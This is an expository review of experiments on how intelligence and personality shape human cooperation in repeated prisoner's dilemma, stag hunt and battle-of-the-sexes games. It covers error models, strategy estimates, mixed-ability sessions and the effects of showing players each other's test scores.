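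Proto and colleagues traced this to caution, a component of conscientiousness in the questionnaire. Cautious people deny that they "jump into things without thinking" or make rash decisions. Players at the top of this scale cooperated 34 to 40 points less than players at the bottom, while no other component of conscientiousness had a clear effect. It makes sense that cautious players would cooperate less, because Always Defect avoids the risk of cooperating with a defector, though it also gives up the much larger gains from a long run of cooperation.

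In a summary for LSE Business Review, the three economists concluded that intelligence is the main condition for a cooperative society, and that warm feelings and good norms have only a small, passing effect. This fits their results for agreeableness better than those for conscientiousness. In the last five matches, 20 per cent of the more conscientious players were still playing Always Defect, compared with 5 per cent of the less conscientious. Over the whole session, the two groups' earnings differed by 4.5 points a round, close to the 5.3-point gap between high and low scorers on the Raven test. One session with unusually little cooperation accounts for some of this. The groups also differed in age and in other personality traits, which makes the comparison less clean than the one by test score. Even so, the difference between the groups had not disappeared by the end.

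### How cooperation broke down

High and low scorers behaved similarly at first, so the gap must come from what happened during play. Proto and colleagues found that low scorers were more likely to defect straight after a round in which both players had cooperated. Such defections were rare overall, at 2.5 per cent of nearly 30,000 choices in the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.75, but a small difference in their frequency can have large effects.

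Suppose, using invented figures, that players in one group defect after mutual cooperation 1 per cent of the time, and players in another group 5 per cent of the time. A cooperating pair in the first group has a 94 per cent chance (0.99⁶) of getting through three more rounds without a defection, compared with 74 per cent (0.95⁶) in the second. Players whose partner has just defected are warier in the next match. Over 20 or 30 matches, cooperation can become common in the first group and break down in the second.

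The groups differed less in how they treated defectors. Both usually answered defection with defection, and high scorers did so slightly more often, if anything. Proto and colleagues think this made high scorers better teachers, because a partner who tried defecting quickly learned that it was unprofitable.

To explain why low scorers broke off cooperation more often, they turned to goal neglect, the failure to apply a known rule. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* recounts that psychologists first designed a test of goal neglect for patients with frontal lobe damage, and then found the same failure in ordinary people. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, argue that people must build a kind of mental program from their instructions. If the instructions are complex, people may fail to follow some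 of the rules, although they can often still recite them. This depends on the total complexity of the instructions, not on how much people have to handle at any one moment. Duncan and colleagues found that goal neglect was more closely related to fluid intelligence than several standard measures of working memory were.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the neglected rule would be to keep cooperating as long as the partner does. The three economists call this explanation a conjecture in the LSE summary.

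### A model of errors

Proto and colleagues put the idea into a formula from the theory of random choice, which Rustichini had developed with Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and two others in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020). Suppose that a player has two possible moves, a better one worth u(y) and a worse one worth u(x). Each value includes both the payoff in this round and what the player can expect from the rest of the match. If Δ is the difference, u(y) − u(x), then the probability of choosing the worse move is

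Pr(error) = 1/(1 + e^(λΔ)).

The number λ is the player's precision. If λ is zero, the player's choice is as random as a coin toss. As λ increases, the probability of an error falls towards zero. Because λ multiplies Δ, the formula also makes errors rarer when they reduce the player's payoff more. Proto and colleagues assume that λ is higher for people with higher test scores.

At δ = 0.75, a player whose partner plays Grim Trigger loses 67 points by defecting, as calculated earlier. The loss is over an expected four rounds, so Δ is 16.75 points a round. If players make this error 2.5 per cent of the time, λ must be about 0.22. A player with half that precision would make it about 14 per cent of the time.

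### Games in which breaking an agreement never pays

Proto and colleagues suspected that ability mattered because players had to weigh a gain now against a loss later. They formed this idea after seeing the prisoner's dilemma results, so those results could not test it. They therefore had other students, again grouped by Raven score, play three more games at δ = 0.75.

One of these games has the same conflict. In the "battle of the sexes with compromise", if both players compromise, each gets 48 points. If only one does, that player gets 12 and the other gets 52. If neither does, each gets 10. A total of 104 students played this game across eight sessions.

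The other two games have no such conflict. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt the stag get 48 points each, and one who hunts it alone gets nothing. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does. Once both are hunting the stag, a player who switches to the hare loses points immediately and probably later too. In the ordinary battle of the sexes, the players must settle on one of two outcomes, each of which gives 48 points to one player and 25 to the other. If they don't, both get nothing. The fair solution is to take turns getting the 48, and a player who breaks the sequence gets nothing that round. In each of these two games, 102 students played for half an hour, about half of them at the University of Minnesota.

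An error here means breaking a working arrangement, for example by hunting a hare after both players had hunted the stag. The table shows how often players made errors, and the score column gives the change in the odds of an error when a player's test score is higher by a tenth of the scale.

| Game | Effect of an error on this round's payoff | Average cost per round (Δ) | Share of errors | Change in odds with a higher score | Points per round, high and low groups |
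|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | gains 2 | 16.75 | 2.5% | −41% | 38.5 and 33.2 |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | gains 4 | 13.1 | 7.4% | −46% | 37.5 and 32.9 |
| Stag hunt | loses 23 | 23 | 0.8% | −16%, not significant | 45.2 and 44.5 |
| Battle of the sexes | loses 25 or 48 | 16.1 | 1.9% | −28%, borderline | 23.9 and 23.1 |

High scorers did clearly better in the two games where an error brings a short-term gain. In the one that allows a compromise, they compromised more often, and the gap widened as it had in the prisoner's dilemma, although in one pair of sessions the low scorers eventually caught up. In the stag hunt, both groups soon settled on the stag. In the battle of the sexes, the groups avoided the zero payoff equally often, but high scorers were over 10 percentage points more likely to take turns, while low scorers more often repeated an outcome that favoured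 the same player. Ability seems to have helped people find a fair arrangement, though it made little difference to average earnings.

If we set λ at 0.22 to match the prisoner's dilemma, the error formula predicts error rates of 0.6 per cent in the stag hunt, 2.8 per cent in the battle of the sexes and 5.3 per cent in the version with compromise, which are not far from the actual rates. But the formula also implies that a higher score should reduce the odds of an error most in the stag hunt, where errors reduce payoffs most. The effect was in fact smallest there, so Proto and colleagues reject the strict version of their model and allow the effect of ability to differ from game to game.

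When Proto and colleagues analysed all four games together, ability had a significantly larger effect in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, although the stag hunt estimate is very imprecise because errors in that game were so rare. The difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes was only borderline significant, and it was not significant in the second half of play. The evidence favours their hypothesis, but it would be stronger with more than two games of each kind.

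The results also don't fit well with goal neglect as Duncan and colleagues describe it. In their account, neglect depends on how complex the rules are. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* similarly reports that people who had to follow one rule at a time missed more targets when the rule came from a set of four than from a set of two. But taking turns is a more complicated rule than "cooperate again", and test scores mattered less for taking turns. The two games with large effects both involve temptation. Low scorers at Warwick may have been less likely to think past an immediate gain, which is a somewhat different weakness from losing track of a complicated rule.

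### Which strategies the players chose

Errors are only part of the explanation, since players may also have chosen different strategies. Strategies can't be observed directly, so Proto and colleagues assumed that each player followed one of six, with occasional errors, and calculated which mixture best explained the moves. High scorers played more rounds in the same time, so the researchers also compared the groups at a point when both had similar experience.

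| Share playing Always Defect, δ = 0.75 | High-score sessions | Low-score sessions |
|---|---|---|
| First five matches | 39% | 37% |
| Five matches at equal experience | 21% | 43% |
| Last five matches | 4% | 44% |

Unlike low scorers, high scorers gave up Always Defect as they gained experience. The 21-point gap in its use at equal experience is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 25 points, but the gap in the last five matches is much too large to be chance. At equal experience, about half of the high scorers played Tit-for-Tat, compared with 29 per cent of the low scorers. High scorers also followed their estimated strategies more closely, making the prescribed move 96 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for low scorers.

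Always Defect was a poor choice even in the low-score sessions. About half of the players there were conditional cooperators, far more than the 16 per cent needed for cooperation to earn more than defection at δ = 0.75. Someone who joined them could expect 36.8 points a round, compared with 30.0 for always defecting. Proto and colleagues point out that players could not know this as the researchers did, because they saw only their own matches. Players who always defect also have little chance to find out, because they get 50 points from a conditional cooperator in the first round and 25 in each round after that, and never see how the match would have gone if they had cooperated.

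At δ = 0.5 the low scorers chose better. At equal experience, 74 per cent of them were playing Always Defect, which earned the most because so few others cooperated. They had difficulty in the longer game because they did not adjust to a setting where cooperation would have earned more.

These estimates also allow the earnings gap at δ = 0.75 to be divided into two parts. At equal experience, the expected payoff was 39.9 points a round in the high-score sessions and 33.6 in the low-score ones, a gap of 6.3. The best available strategy would have earned 42.4 points in the high-score sessions and 36.8 in the low-score ones. This difference of 5.6 points comes entirely from how the other players in the session behaved. The other 0.7 points arise because high scorers' own choices were closer to the best available. By this reckoning, about 90 per cent of the gap is due to better coordination by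 the group and 10 per cent to better choices by individuals given how the group was playing. The two parts are connected, because a student who switched from Always Defect to conditional cooperation also raised everyone else's expected payoff.

### A slip or a decision?

Proto and colleagues count any defection straight after mutual cooperation as an error, because none of the six strategies they considered calls for it. But a player might plan to cooperate for two rounds and then defect before the partner does. Proto and colleagues would count this deliberate defection as an error because the plan is not among the six.

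The plan would still be bad for a player who cares only about points. Against Grim Trigger, defecting earns more points only if the chance of another round is below 8 per cent, and the true chance was 75 per cent. A player might instead fear that the partner is about to defect for good. Cooperating gains 67 points over the match if this fear is wrong and loses 13 if it is right, so defecting makes sense only if the player is at least 84 per cent sure. After a round of mutual cooperation, being that sure would have been a bad mistake. Defecting to exploit a cooperative partner makes sense only if the player is about 89 per cent sure that the partner will go on cooperating whatever happens, and Always Cooperate was rare in every session.

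The defections usually cost the defector money, but that doesn't prove they were slips. A player may have misjudged the odds, enjoyed coming out ahead of the partner, or grown bored after 80 rounds. In psychological tests of goal neglect, the experimenter gives people a rule and can check that they still remember it. The Warwick players were given no rule to follow, so the researchers had to infer what each player meant to do.

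After the game, Proto and colleagues asked players how many defections they would tolerate before they stopped cooperating, and whether they would resume if the other player did. At δ = 0.75, 65 per cent of high scorers and 59 per cent of low scorers described some form of Tit-for-Tat, sometimes a more patient version. Far fewer low scorers played that way by the end, so some seem to have known the rule but not applied it. But the questions gave players no way to say that they had defected from the start, so the answers probably overstate how many had a cooperative plan.

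High scorers took longer to defect than to cooperate. In the battle of the sexes with compromise, they also took longer to break a compromise than to keep it. Proto and colleagues conclude that cooperation had become a habit for high scorers and that defecting took thought. If so, at least some of the defections they class as errors were deliberate. The theory of goal neglect is meant to explain defections by low scorers, but their response times in the prisoner's dilemma hardly differed between cooperating and defecting.

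Later experiments address the problem more directly. At Heidelberg, Proto and colleagues separated failures to keep track of a plan from failures to make the move it calls for. Other researchers have looked for deliberate late defection by having people play against a computer whose strategy the players knew.

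## Heidelberg: mixed groups, and players told each other's scores

At Warwick, low scorers seemed to gain from playing in groups of mixed ability, and high scorers did not detectably lose. Proto and colleagues studied this more closely in 2018 at the University of Heidelberg, where 214 participants took the Raven test and came back two days later to play the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same as before, and δ was 0.75 throughout. The researchers also used the data to study the kinds of errors players make and how errors affect which strategies survive in a group. In a later experiment, they and a colleague told players roughly how their partners had scored.

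### Separate and mixed groups

About half of the participants (108) played in separated sessions, four for people above the median score and four for the rest. The other 106 played in eight mixed sessions. The researchers ranked these people by score and assigned them alternately to one session or another, so that each session had a similar spread of ability. On an IQ scale, low scorers ranged from about 76 to 106 and high scorers from 102 to 127, so some "low" scorers were of average ability or slightly above. Match lengths had differed by chance between the groups at Warwick. At Heidelberg, every session used the same sequence of lengths, which the researchers had drawn at random in advance, so such differences could not affect the comparison.

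In a working version of the study, *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2020) report that players cooperated 87.5 per cent of the time in the high-score sessions, 79.5 per cent in the mixed ones and 56.1 per cent in the low-score ones. If mixing made no difference, the rate in the mixed sessions should have been about 72 per cent, halfway between the other two.

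The high-score sessions' advantage was mainly at the start. Over the first 20 matches, they cooperated about 10 percentage points more than the mixed sessions, while the low-score sessions cooperated about 22 points less. After that, the high-score lead shrank to 7 points, which could be due to chance, but the low-score sessions remained about as far behind. Cooperation in the low-score sessions still rose slowly, though it never became general, whereas at Warwick it had ended at about 40 per cent.

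The tables in the working version imply that low scorers gained nearly three times as much from mixing as high scorers lost. Over an equal number of matches, the implied earnings for low scorers were 36.3 points a round among themselves and 41.5 in mixed sessions, compared with 44.1 and 42.3 for high scorers. Average earnings were 40.2 in separate groups and 41.9 in mixed ones.

The best evidence that the group itself matters comes from people near the middle of the range, because their ability differs little across session types. When Proto and colleagues left out the top and bottom thirds of scorers, the gap in cooperation between low-score and mixed sessions grew to about 30 points. All these figures come from 16 sessions, only four of them high-score and four low-score, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But the separated sessions repeated the Warwick result in another country.

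### Learning from partners

As at Warwick, ability did not predict who cooperated in the first round. The only trait with a clear effect then was risk aversion, which made people less likely to cooperate. The groups' cooperation rates diverged as players gained experience. Players whose earlier partners had opened with cooperation were more likely to do so themselves, and low scorers met more such partners in mixed sessions.

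In the Warwick paper, the three economists had suggested that high scorers teach others to cooperate by reliably punishing defection. The Heidelberg data offer some support for this. After a partner defected, high scorers were less likely to cooperate in mixed sessions than in sessions of their own. Low scorers responded to defection in much the same way whether or not their sessions were mixed.

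High scorers who had met several unreliable partners may have stopped cooperating to avoid further losses rather than to teach a lesson, and their moves would look the same either way. Teaching also has limited benefit for the teacher, because at δ = 0.75 a match lasts only three more rounds on average, and any benefit after that goes to the pupil's later partners. In the working version, Proto and colleagues say that there is no active teaching in their setting and that players revise their beliefs by watching what partners do.

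### Losing track and slipping

To explain why high scorers became harsher, Proto and colleagues built a model in which players make errors. Each strategy in the model is an automaton, a simple machine with a few internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a rule determines the next state from the moves both players just made.

Always Defect needs only one state. Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat each have two, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Grim Trigger never leaves the punishing state, whereas in Tit-for-Tat the partner's last move alone determines the next state.

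Players can make two kinds of error. In an error in transition, the player moves to the wrong state, for example by forgetting that the partner cooperated and starting to punish. In an error in action, the player is in the right state but makes the wrong move. Proto and colleagues attribute errors in transition mainly to failures of working memory, and errors in action to carelessness or distraction. Always Defect has only one state, so a player using it cannot make an error in transition. This gives the strategy an advantage when memory is poor.

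Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate in round one. Ann then makes an error in transition, the only error either player makes. The table lists Ann's move and points first, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | Two Grim Trigger players | Points | Two Tit-for-Tat players | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 48, 48 | C, C | 48, 48 |
| 2 | D, C | 50, 12 | D, C | 50, 12 |
| 3 | D, D | 25, 25 | C, D | 12, 50 |
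| 4 | D, D | 25, 25 | D, C | 50, 12 |
| 5 | D, D | 25, 25 | C, D | 12, 50 |
| Total | | 173, 135 | | 172, 172 |

Without the error, each would have earned 240 points. Both pairs lose a lot, but the Grim Trigger pair loses more. At δ = 0.75, a match that reaches round two lasts four more rounds on average, counting round two, and a pair that keeps cooperating can expect to earn 384 points in total over those rounds. After Ann's error, the expected total is 248 for the Tit-for-Tat pair and 212 for the Grim Trigger pair.

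Tit-for-Tat also makes it easier to recover cooperation. If Ben forgets to retaliate in round three, both players cooperate again. When each player makes an error in transition 5 per cent of the time, such a lapse has about a 1 in 21 chance of happening in any round. A lapse by the other player is just as likely, and leads to mutual defection. Two Grim Trigger players resume cooperation only if both mistakenly leave the punishing state at the same time, which has a 1 in 400 chance.

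### Why errors favour Always Defect

The table shows the average points per round each strategy earns against the others at δ = 0.75 when errors can happen at any time, counting only errors in transition. The figures for a 25 per cent error rate are from the working version, and the same equations give those for 5 per cent.

| | No errors | 5% errors | 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tit-for-Tat players | 48 | 44.3 | 39.2 |
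| Two Grim Trigger players | 48 | 43.3 | 37.6 |
| Always Defect against either | 31.3 | 32.2 | 35.9 |
| Either against Always Defect | 21.8 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| Two Always Defect players | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of Tit-for-Tat players at which it matches Always Defect | 16% | 24% | 64% |
| Share of Grim Trigger players at which it matches Always Defect | 16% | 25% | 77% |

As errors increase, conditional cooperators earn less from one another because they repeatedly start punishing each other. They also earn less against Always Defect because they sometimes forget that they are punishing and cooperate again, which raises the defector's earnings. Two players who always defect earn 25 points however poor their memories are.

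Now suppose that a large group starts with some mixture of Always Defect and Tit-for-Tat, and that players gradually switch to whichever earns more. With no errors, Always Defect takes over if fewer than 16 per cent start with Tit-for-Tat. Above that share, everyone ends up cooperating. The threshold rises to 24 per cent with 5 per cent errors, and to 64 per cent with 25 per cent errors. The set of starting mixtures that lead to Always Defect, which Proto and colleagues call its basin of attraction, is therefore four times as large with 25 per cent errors as with none.

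With Grim Trigger included, there are three basins. Without errors, Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat earn the same, so nothing determines which of them spreads. Even a tiny error rate breaks the tie and gives Tit-for-Tat the largest basin, because it recovers from errors more easily. Its advantage over Grim Trigger fades as errors become common, and at an error rate of 25 per cent its basin is the smallest. Harsher strategies therefore become more likely to win as errors increase. This result holds whether players imitate successful partners or work out the best response to the current mixture of strategies.

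A higher δ has the opposite effect because it increases both the value of lasting cooperation and the loss from permanent punishment. With these payoffs, the conditional strategy that can survive a moderately high error rate is Grim Trigger if δ is below about 0.82 and Tit-for-Tat if it is above.

The model predicts the right direction, but at the average error rates the effect looks too small to explain the low-score sessions. In the first five matches of those sessions, a little over 40 per cent of players used Always Defect, so nearly 60 per cent did not. At a 5 per cent error rate, only about a quarter of players need to use Tit-for-Tat for the group to move towards cooperation. If we add errors in action and use the rates estimated for the first half of these sessions, the share needed is still only about 32 per cent. On these figures, the low-score groups started well above the share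 needed, and Always Defect did become less common, falling to just above 20 per cent. Proto and colleagues suggest that frequent errors early in the session pushed these groups towards Always Defect, and that later improvement could not fully undo this. This requires early error rates well above the half-session averages, and they say the average could reach 25 per cent or more in early matches. At that rate, 64 per cent of players would need to use Tit-for-Tat, slightly more than the nearly 60 per cent who were not using Always Defect.

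### How many errors players made

Proto and colleagues estimated error rates by finding the strategy that best fitted each player's moves in each block of five matches, allowing for both types of error.

| | High scorers, separated | High scorers, mixed | Low scorers, mixed | Low scorers, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 6.0% | 8.4% | 13.4% | 29.0% |
| Errors in action | 2.8% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
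| Errors in transition | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

In the separated sessions, low scorers made more errors of both types, as the model assumes. Across all participants, an IQ 15 points higher was associated with an error rate about 1.7 percentage points lower in action and 0.8 points lower in transition. Practice reduced errors in action in every group. High scorers also got better at keeping track. Their errors in transition fell from about 2 per cent in the first half of a session to under 1 per cent in the second. Low scorers in separated sessions hardly improved at this (2.7 to 2.5 per cent), which fits the idea that working memory limits them.

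The mixed sessions fit the model less well, because high and low scorers in them did not differ significantly in either type of error. Low scorers in mixed sessions made far fewer errors in action than those in separated sessions, although they were no more able. The model assumes that players bring their error rates with them and that these shape the group's strategies, but the group also seems to affect the error rates. Proto and colleagues suggest that low scorers concentrated harder when their partners punished more.

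The two types of error are also hard to tell apart from the moves alone. If a Tit-for-Tat player defects after the partner has cooperated, the player may have lost track or may have slipped. Play continues the same way in either case, because the next state depends only on what the partner does now. On the opening move, only a slip is possible, because there is nothing to lose track of yet. For a Tit-for-Tat player, the estimate of memory failures therefore depends on how much more often the player departs from the strategy later in a match than at the start. Boredom or a deliberate attempt to exploit the partner could produce the same pattern. Heidelberg therefore defines the errors seen at Warwick more clearly, but doesn't settle whether they were mistakes or deliberate choices.

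A similar problem affects one piece of evidence that high scorers became harsher. Always Cooperate was among the best-fitting strategies for 66 per cent of high scorers' blocks in separated sessions and 56 per cent in mixed ones. But when both players cooperate throughout, Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger all fit perfectly, so Always Cooperate is among the best fits even for a player who would have punished a defection. The drop may therefore show only that high scorers in mixed groups had more defections to punish. Comparing how they responded to an actual defection gives better evidence, because the players were then in the same situation.

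### When a computer makes the errors

Players become more forgiving in experiments where the researchers introduce the errors themselves. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 people at Harvard to play indefinitely repeated games with δ = 7/8. In the main conditions, a computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew this, and the computer told them when it had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's.

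In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, against 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without noise. They were also somewhat more likely to return to cooperation after it had broken down. Many used strategies that are rare in ordinary games, such as Tit-for-Two-Tats, which punishes only after two defections. This patience did not fully offset the noise. With the most favourable payoffs, players cooperated 78 per cent of the time with no noise, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, which succeeded.

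Errors made people harsher at Heidelberg and more lenient at Harvard, possibly because the Harvard errors came from a computer. Proto and colleagues point out that punishing a partner cannot make a computer more accurate, but it might make a careless partner pay attention. The Harvard players also had good reason to doubt that a defection was intended, whereas nobody had told the Heidelberg players to expect mistakes. In a related experiment by Rand and Fudenberg, players could see what their partner had meant to do. Most responded only to the intention, and they cooperated about as much as people do without noise.

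The choice of strategies in the Heidelberg model may also explain part of the contrast. The model includes only Always Defect, which never cooperates, and Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat, which both punish the first defection. Players in the model cannot respond to errors by waiting for a second defection before punishing, which was a common response at Harvard.

### What players expect of one another

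Slow learning may also help explain why many low scorers continued to defect. Proto and colleagues fitted a model that Dal Bó and Fréchette had used for their 2011 experiment. In the model, each player counts how many partners seem to be cooperators and how many defectors, and gives older matches less weight. The parameter θ sets how quickly old evidence fades, from θ = 0, where only the latest partner counts, to θ = 1, where all partners count equally. The average estimate was 0.58, which gives a partner from four matches earlier about 11 per cent of the weight of the latest one.

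In these estimates, people with higher IQs had lower values of θ (a correlation of −0.35), so they revised their expectations faster. IQ was unrelated to the model's second number, which measures how reliably players choose the better move given what they expect. Low scorers in mixed sessions also updated faster than those in separated ones, perhaps because their higher-scoring partners played more consistently and so were easier to predict.

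Faster updating isn't always better, because it gives less weight to older evidence. If the share of cooperators in the room were fixed, a player should weight all past partners equally. But the share was rising in these sessions, so recent partners were a better guide. A player who gave too much weight to early defections would be slow to notice that cooperation had become worthwhile.

These conclusions rest on estimates for only 129 of the 214 participants, and on beliefs that the researchers inferred from choices. A player who remained pessimistic and one who enjoyed defecting could make the same moves. Asking players what they expect is more direct. Gill and Rosokha did this in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, which also included a Raven test and personality measures.

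### Telling players the scores

Players in the mixed sessions knew nothing about one another's ability. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when they do. The researchers recruited 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt. Of these, 100 played the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and δ = 0.75, and the rest played two versions of the battle of the sexes. Before playing, everyone took the 36-item Raven test, having been warned that other participants might later see their score anonymously.

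In about half of the sessions, a line on the screen then showed each player's own score, the range of scores in the room and a band of two neighbouring scores that included the partner's. Players saw a band rather than the exact score so that they could not easily recognise someone they had met before. In the remaining sessions, that part of the screen was blank. The researchers never called the task an intelligence test. Everyone played 26 matches, and partners' scores always differed by at least one point.

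Showing players each other's scores made them about 12 percentage points less likely to open a match with cooperation over the whole session. The effect grew with the gap between the partners' scores, even in the first round of the session, before players had any experience of each other. It must therefore have come from what players expected or felt on seeing the scores.

Lambrecht and colleagues conclude that high scorers trust low scorers less. When players could see that they had the higher score in a pair, their odds of opening with cooperation were almost 80 per cent lower than in the sessions without scores, and the probability was about 12.5 percentage points lower. As a result, their lower-scoring partners earned about 2.3 points less in opening rounds, while the higher-scoring players' earnings hardly changed.

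It is less clear that the higher-scoring players reacted more strongly. The odds for the lower-scoring players fell by nearly as much, about 73 per cent, although this estimate was only borderline significant. Both estimates are too imprecise for the difference between them to mean much. Lambrecht and colleagues raise the possibility that lower-scoring players expected distrust and defected first.

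The estimated strategies are also hard to reconcile with a simple loss of trust. Among players with the higher score in a pair, Always Defect was about as common with the scores visible (14 per cent in the first half of the session) as without them (13 per cent). Always Cooperate fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while Tit-for-Tat rose from 42 to 56 per cent. This suggests they became less willing to cooperate unconditionally, but it doesn't explain why they opened with cooperation less often, since Tit-for-Tat also begins by cooperating. Among lower-scoring players, the estimated share of Always Defect fell from 25 to 17 per cent. Lambrecht and colleagues did not ask players what they expected, so distrust remains an inference, and some players may instead have wanted to beat a partner they had already outscored.

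Still, cooperation fell overall when players were told each other's scores. The earlier Heidelberg experiment, in which mixing helped low scorers, kept players anonymous. If their partners had known their scores, low scorers might have met less cooperation at the start and had less chance to learn from it.

### Scores and bargaining power

In the milder version of the battle of the sexes, which was the same game used at Warwick, one player gets 48 points and the other 25 if they coordinate, and both get nothing if they don't. The more unequal version changes the 25 to 12. The milder version had 170 players and the more unequal one had 160. Taking turns getting the 48 points would earn each player an average of 36.5 points a round in the milder version and 30 in the more unequal one.

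In the milder game, higher-scoring players chose the move that led to their own preferred outcome about 6 percentage points more often when scores were visible than in sessions without scores. People near the middle of the range had the higher score in some pairs and the lower score in others, so Lambrecht and colleagues could compare the same people in both positions. With scores visible, these people were about 9 percentage points more likely to insist on their preferred outcome when they had the higher score than when they had the lower one.

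Higher-scoring players did not reach their preferred outcome more often by insisting on it, and their partners reached theirs about 6 percentage points less often. Pairs more often failed to coordinate, and they took turns less. Most of the changes in strategy had faded by the second half of the session, as players learned from experience.

In the more unequal game, the higher-scoring players did not become more assertive when scores were visible. If anything, the lower-scoring players did, and they reached their preferred outcome about 5 points more often. Visible scores made no clear difference to how often pairs coordinated. Lambrecht and colleagues state that pairs coordinated more often in this game with scores visible than in the milder game without them, but their own estimates imply that the odds of coordinating were about 32 per cent lower. The 38 per cent increase they cite measures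 how much the effect of visible scores differed between the two games, not how much coordination differed.

Their explanation for the difference between the games is that a player who always concedes gets 25 points a round in the milder game but only 12 in the unequal one. Lower-scoring players may refuse to accept so little, and partners who foresee this have less reason to insist. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that knowing each other's scores made higher-scoring players more forceful only in the milder game.

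## Games with a known end and games without one

In the Warwick and Heidelberg experiments, every match of the prisoner's dilemma could go on for another round, so they can't show how ability affects cooperation when players know which round is the last. Kawamura and colleagues had 368 adults play the same dilemma either with a known last round or without one. Higher scorers cooperated more than lower scorers in only one of the four versions, the longer game without a known end. They cooperated less in the other three, though in one the difference was very small.

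### Four versions of one game

The participants lived near Osaka and were 18 to 85 years old, with an average age of 56. Each played one of four versions of the game. In one version every match lasted two rounds, and in another every match lasted four. In the other two versions, the experimenter drew one of four cards in front of everyone after each round, and a joker ended the match. With two jokers among the cards, δ was 0.5 and matches lasted two rounds on average. With one joker, δ was 0.75 and the average was four rounds. People played ten matches in the two-round versions and five in the four-round versions, and nobody met the same partner twice.

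The payoffs came from an experiment that Dal Bó had run with students in Los Angeles. Two cooperators earned 75 points each, and two defectors earned 45 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator earned 10. In Osaka, each point was worth one yen.

These payoffs make cooperation harder to sustain than at Warwick. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 5/11 (about 0.45), and it is risk dominant only if δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.5, it is therefore an equilibrium but not risk dominant. Over a match, Grim Trigger then earns 5 points more than Always Defect against a conditional cooperator, but 35 points less against a partner who always defects. A player would need to expect about 88 per cent (35/40) of the others to be conditional cooperators for cooperating to be the better choice. At δ = 0.75, the gain rises to 65 points and the share needed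 falls to 35 per cent. The share needed in the shorter game at Warwick was 38 per cent, so even the most favourable version in Osaka was about as hard as the Warwick game in which cooperation usually collapsed.

The same shares apply when the players know the length of the match, because four certain rounds are worth as much as four expected ones. Embrey and colleagues use this calculation to measure how attractive cooperation is in finitely repeated games. But with a known end, Grim Trigger is no longer the best reply to itself, since a player can always gain 25 points by defecting in the last round. Comparing two versions with the same average length therefore nearly isolates the effect of a known end.

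### Who adjusted to the game

Kawamura and colleagues classed people as higher scorers if they answered at least 9 of the 16 Raven test questions correctly. The table shows how often each group cooperated.

| Version | Share of conditional cooperators needed | Higher scorers, all rounds | Lower scorers, all rounds | Higher scorers, opening round | Lower scorers, opening round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
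| No known end, four rounds expected | 35% | 38.0% | 29.2% | 49.2% | 34.8% |
| No known end, two rounds expected | 88% | 22.9% | 26.9% | 24.1% | 26.7% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22.6% | 24.9% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
| Exactly two rounds | 88% | 15.8% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 26.0% |

The order of the two groups reverses because the higher scorers' cooperation varied by 22 points between versions of the game and the lower scorers' by only 4. Lower scorers did open with cooperation more often in the longer indefinite game than in the shorter one, but they did not keep it up.

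Higher scorers responded both to the length of the game and to whether they knew when it would end. When they didn't know, they cooperated 15 points more in the four-round games and 7 points more in the two-round games. When they did know, they cooperated more in four-round games than in two-round games. Backward induction implies defection in both, but cooperating more in the longer game makes sense for a player who thinks that some partners are conditional cooperators, because that player has more to gain from four rounds than from two.

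In the longer indefinite game, higher scorers cooperated more than lower scorers only after gaining experience. In the first match, lower scorers cooperated slightly more than higher scorers in all four versions, and in the longer indefinite game the rates were 40 and 35 per cent. In later matches of that game, the lower scorers' rate fell to 26 per cent, while the higher scorers' rate was 39 per cent. The groups at Warwick and Heidelberg had also started out much alike and diverged as they played.

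Kawamura and colleagues write in their text that higher scorers cooperated somewhat more in the indefinite game with two expected rounds, but their table shows them cooperating less. The table is almost certainly right, because its figures produce the overall cooperation rate they give for this version, 25.4 per cent, whereas swapping the two groups' rates would give 24.4 per cent.

### Strategies and responses to the partner

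Kawamura and colleagues estimated which strategies people used in the two indefinite games. At δ = 0.5, about three quarters of both higher and lower scorers played Always Defect. At δ = 0.75, the share fell to 43 per cent among higher scorers and 61 per cent among lower scorers. In that game, 32 per cent of higher scorers played Tit-for-Tat and 14 per cent played Grim Trigger, compared with 7 and 19 per cent of lower scorers.

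This helps explain why the lower scorers' cooperation hardly rose even though fewer of them always defected. A player using Grim Trigger cooperates only once with a partner who always defects, and stops cooperating for good after a single mistaken defection. The estimates imply that lower scorers made the move their strategy called for about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for higher scorers.

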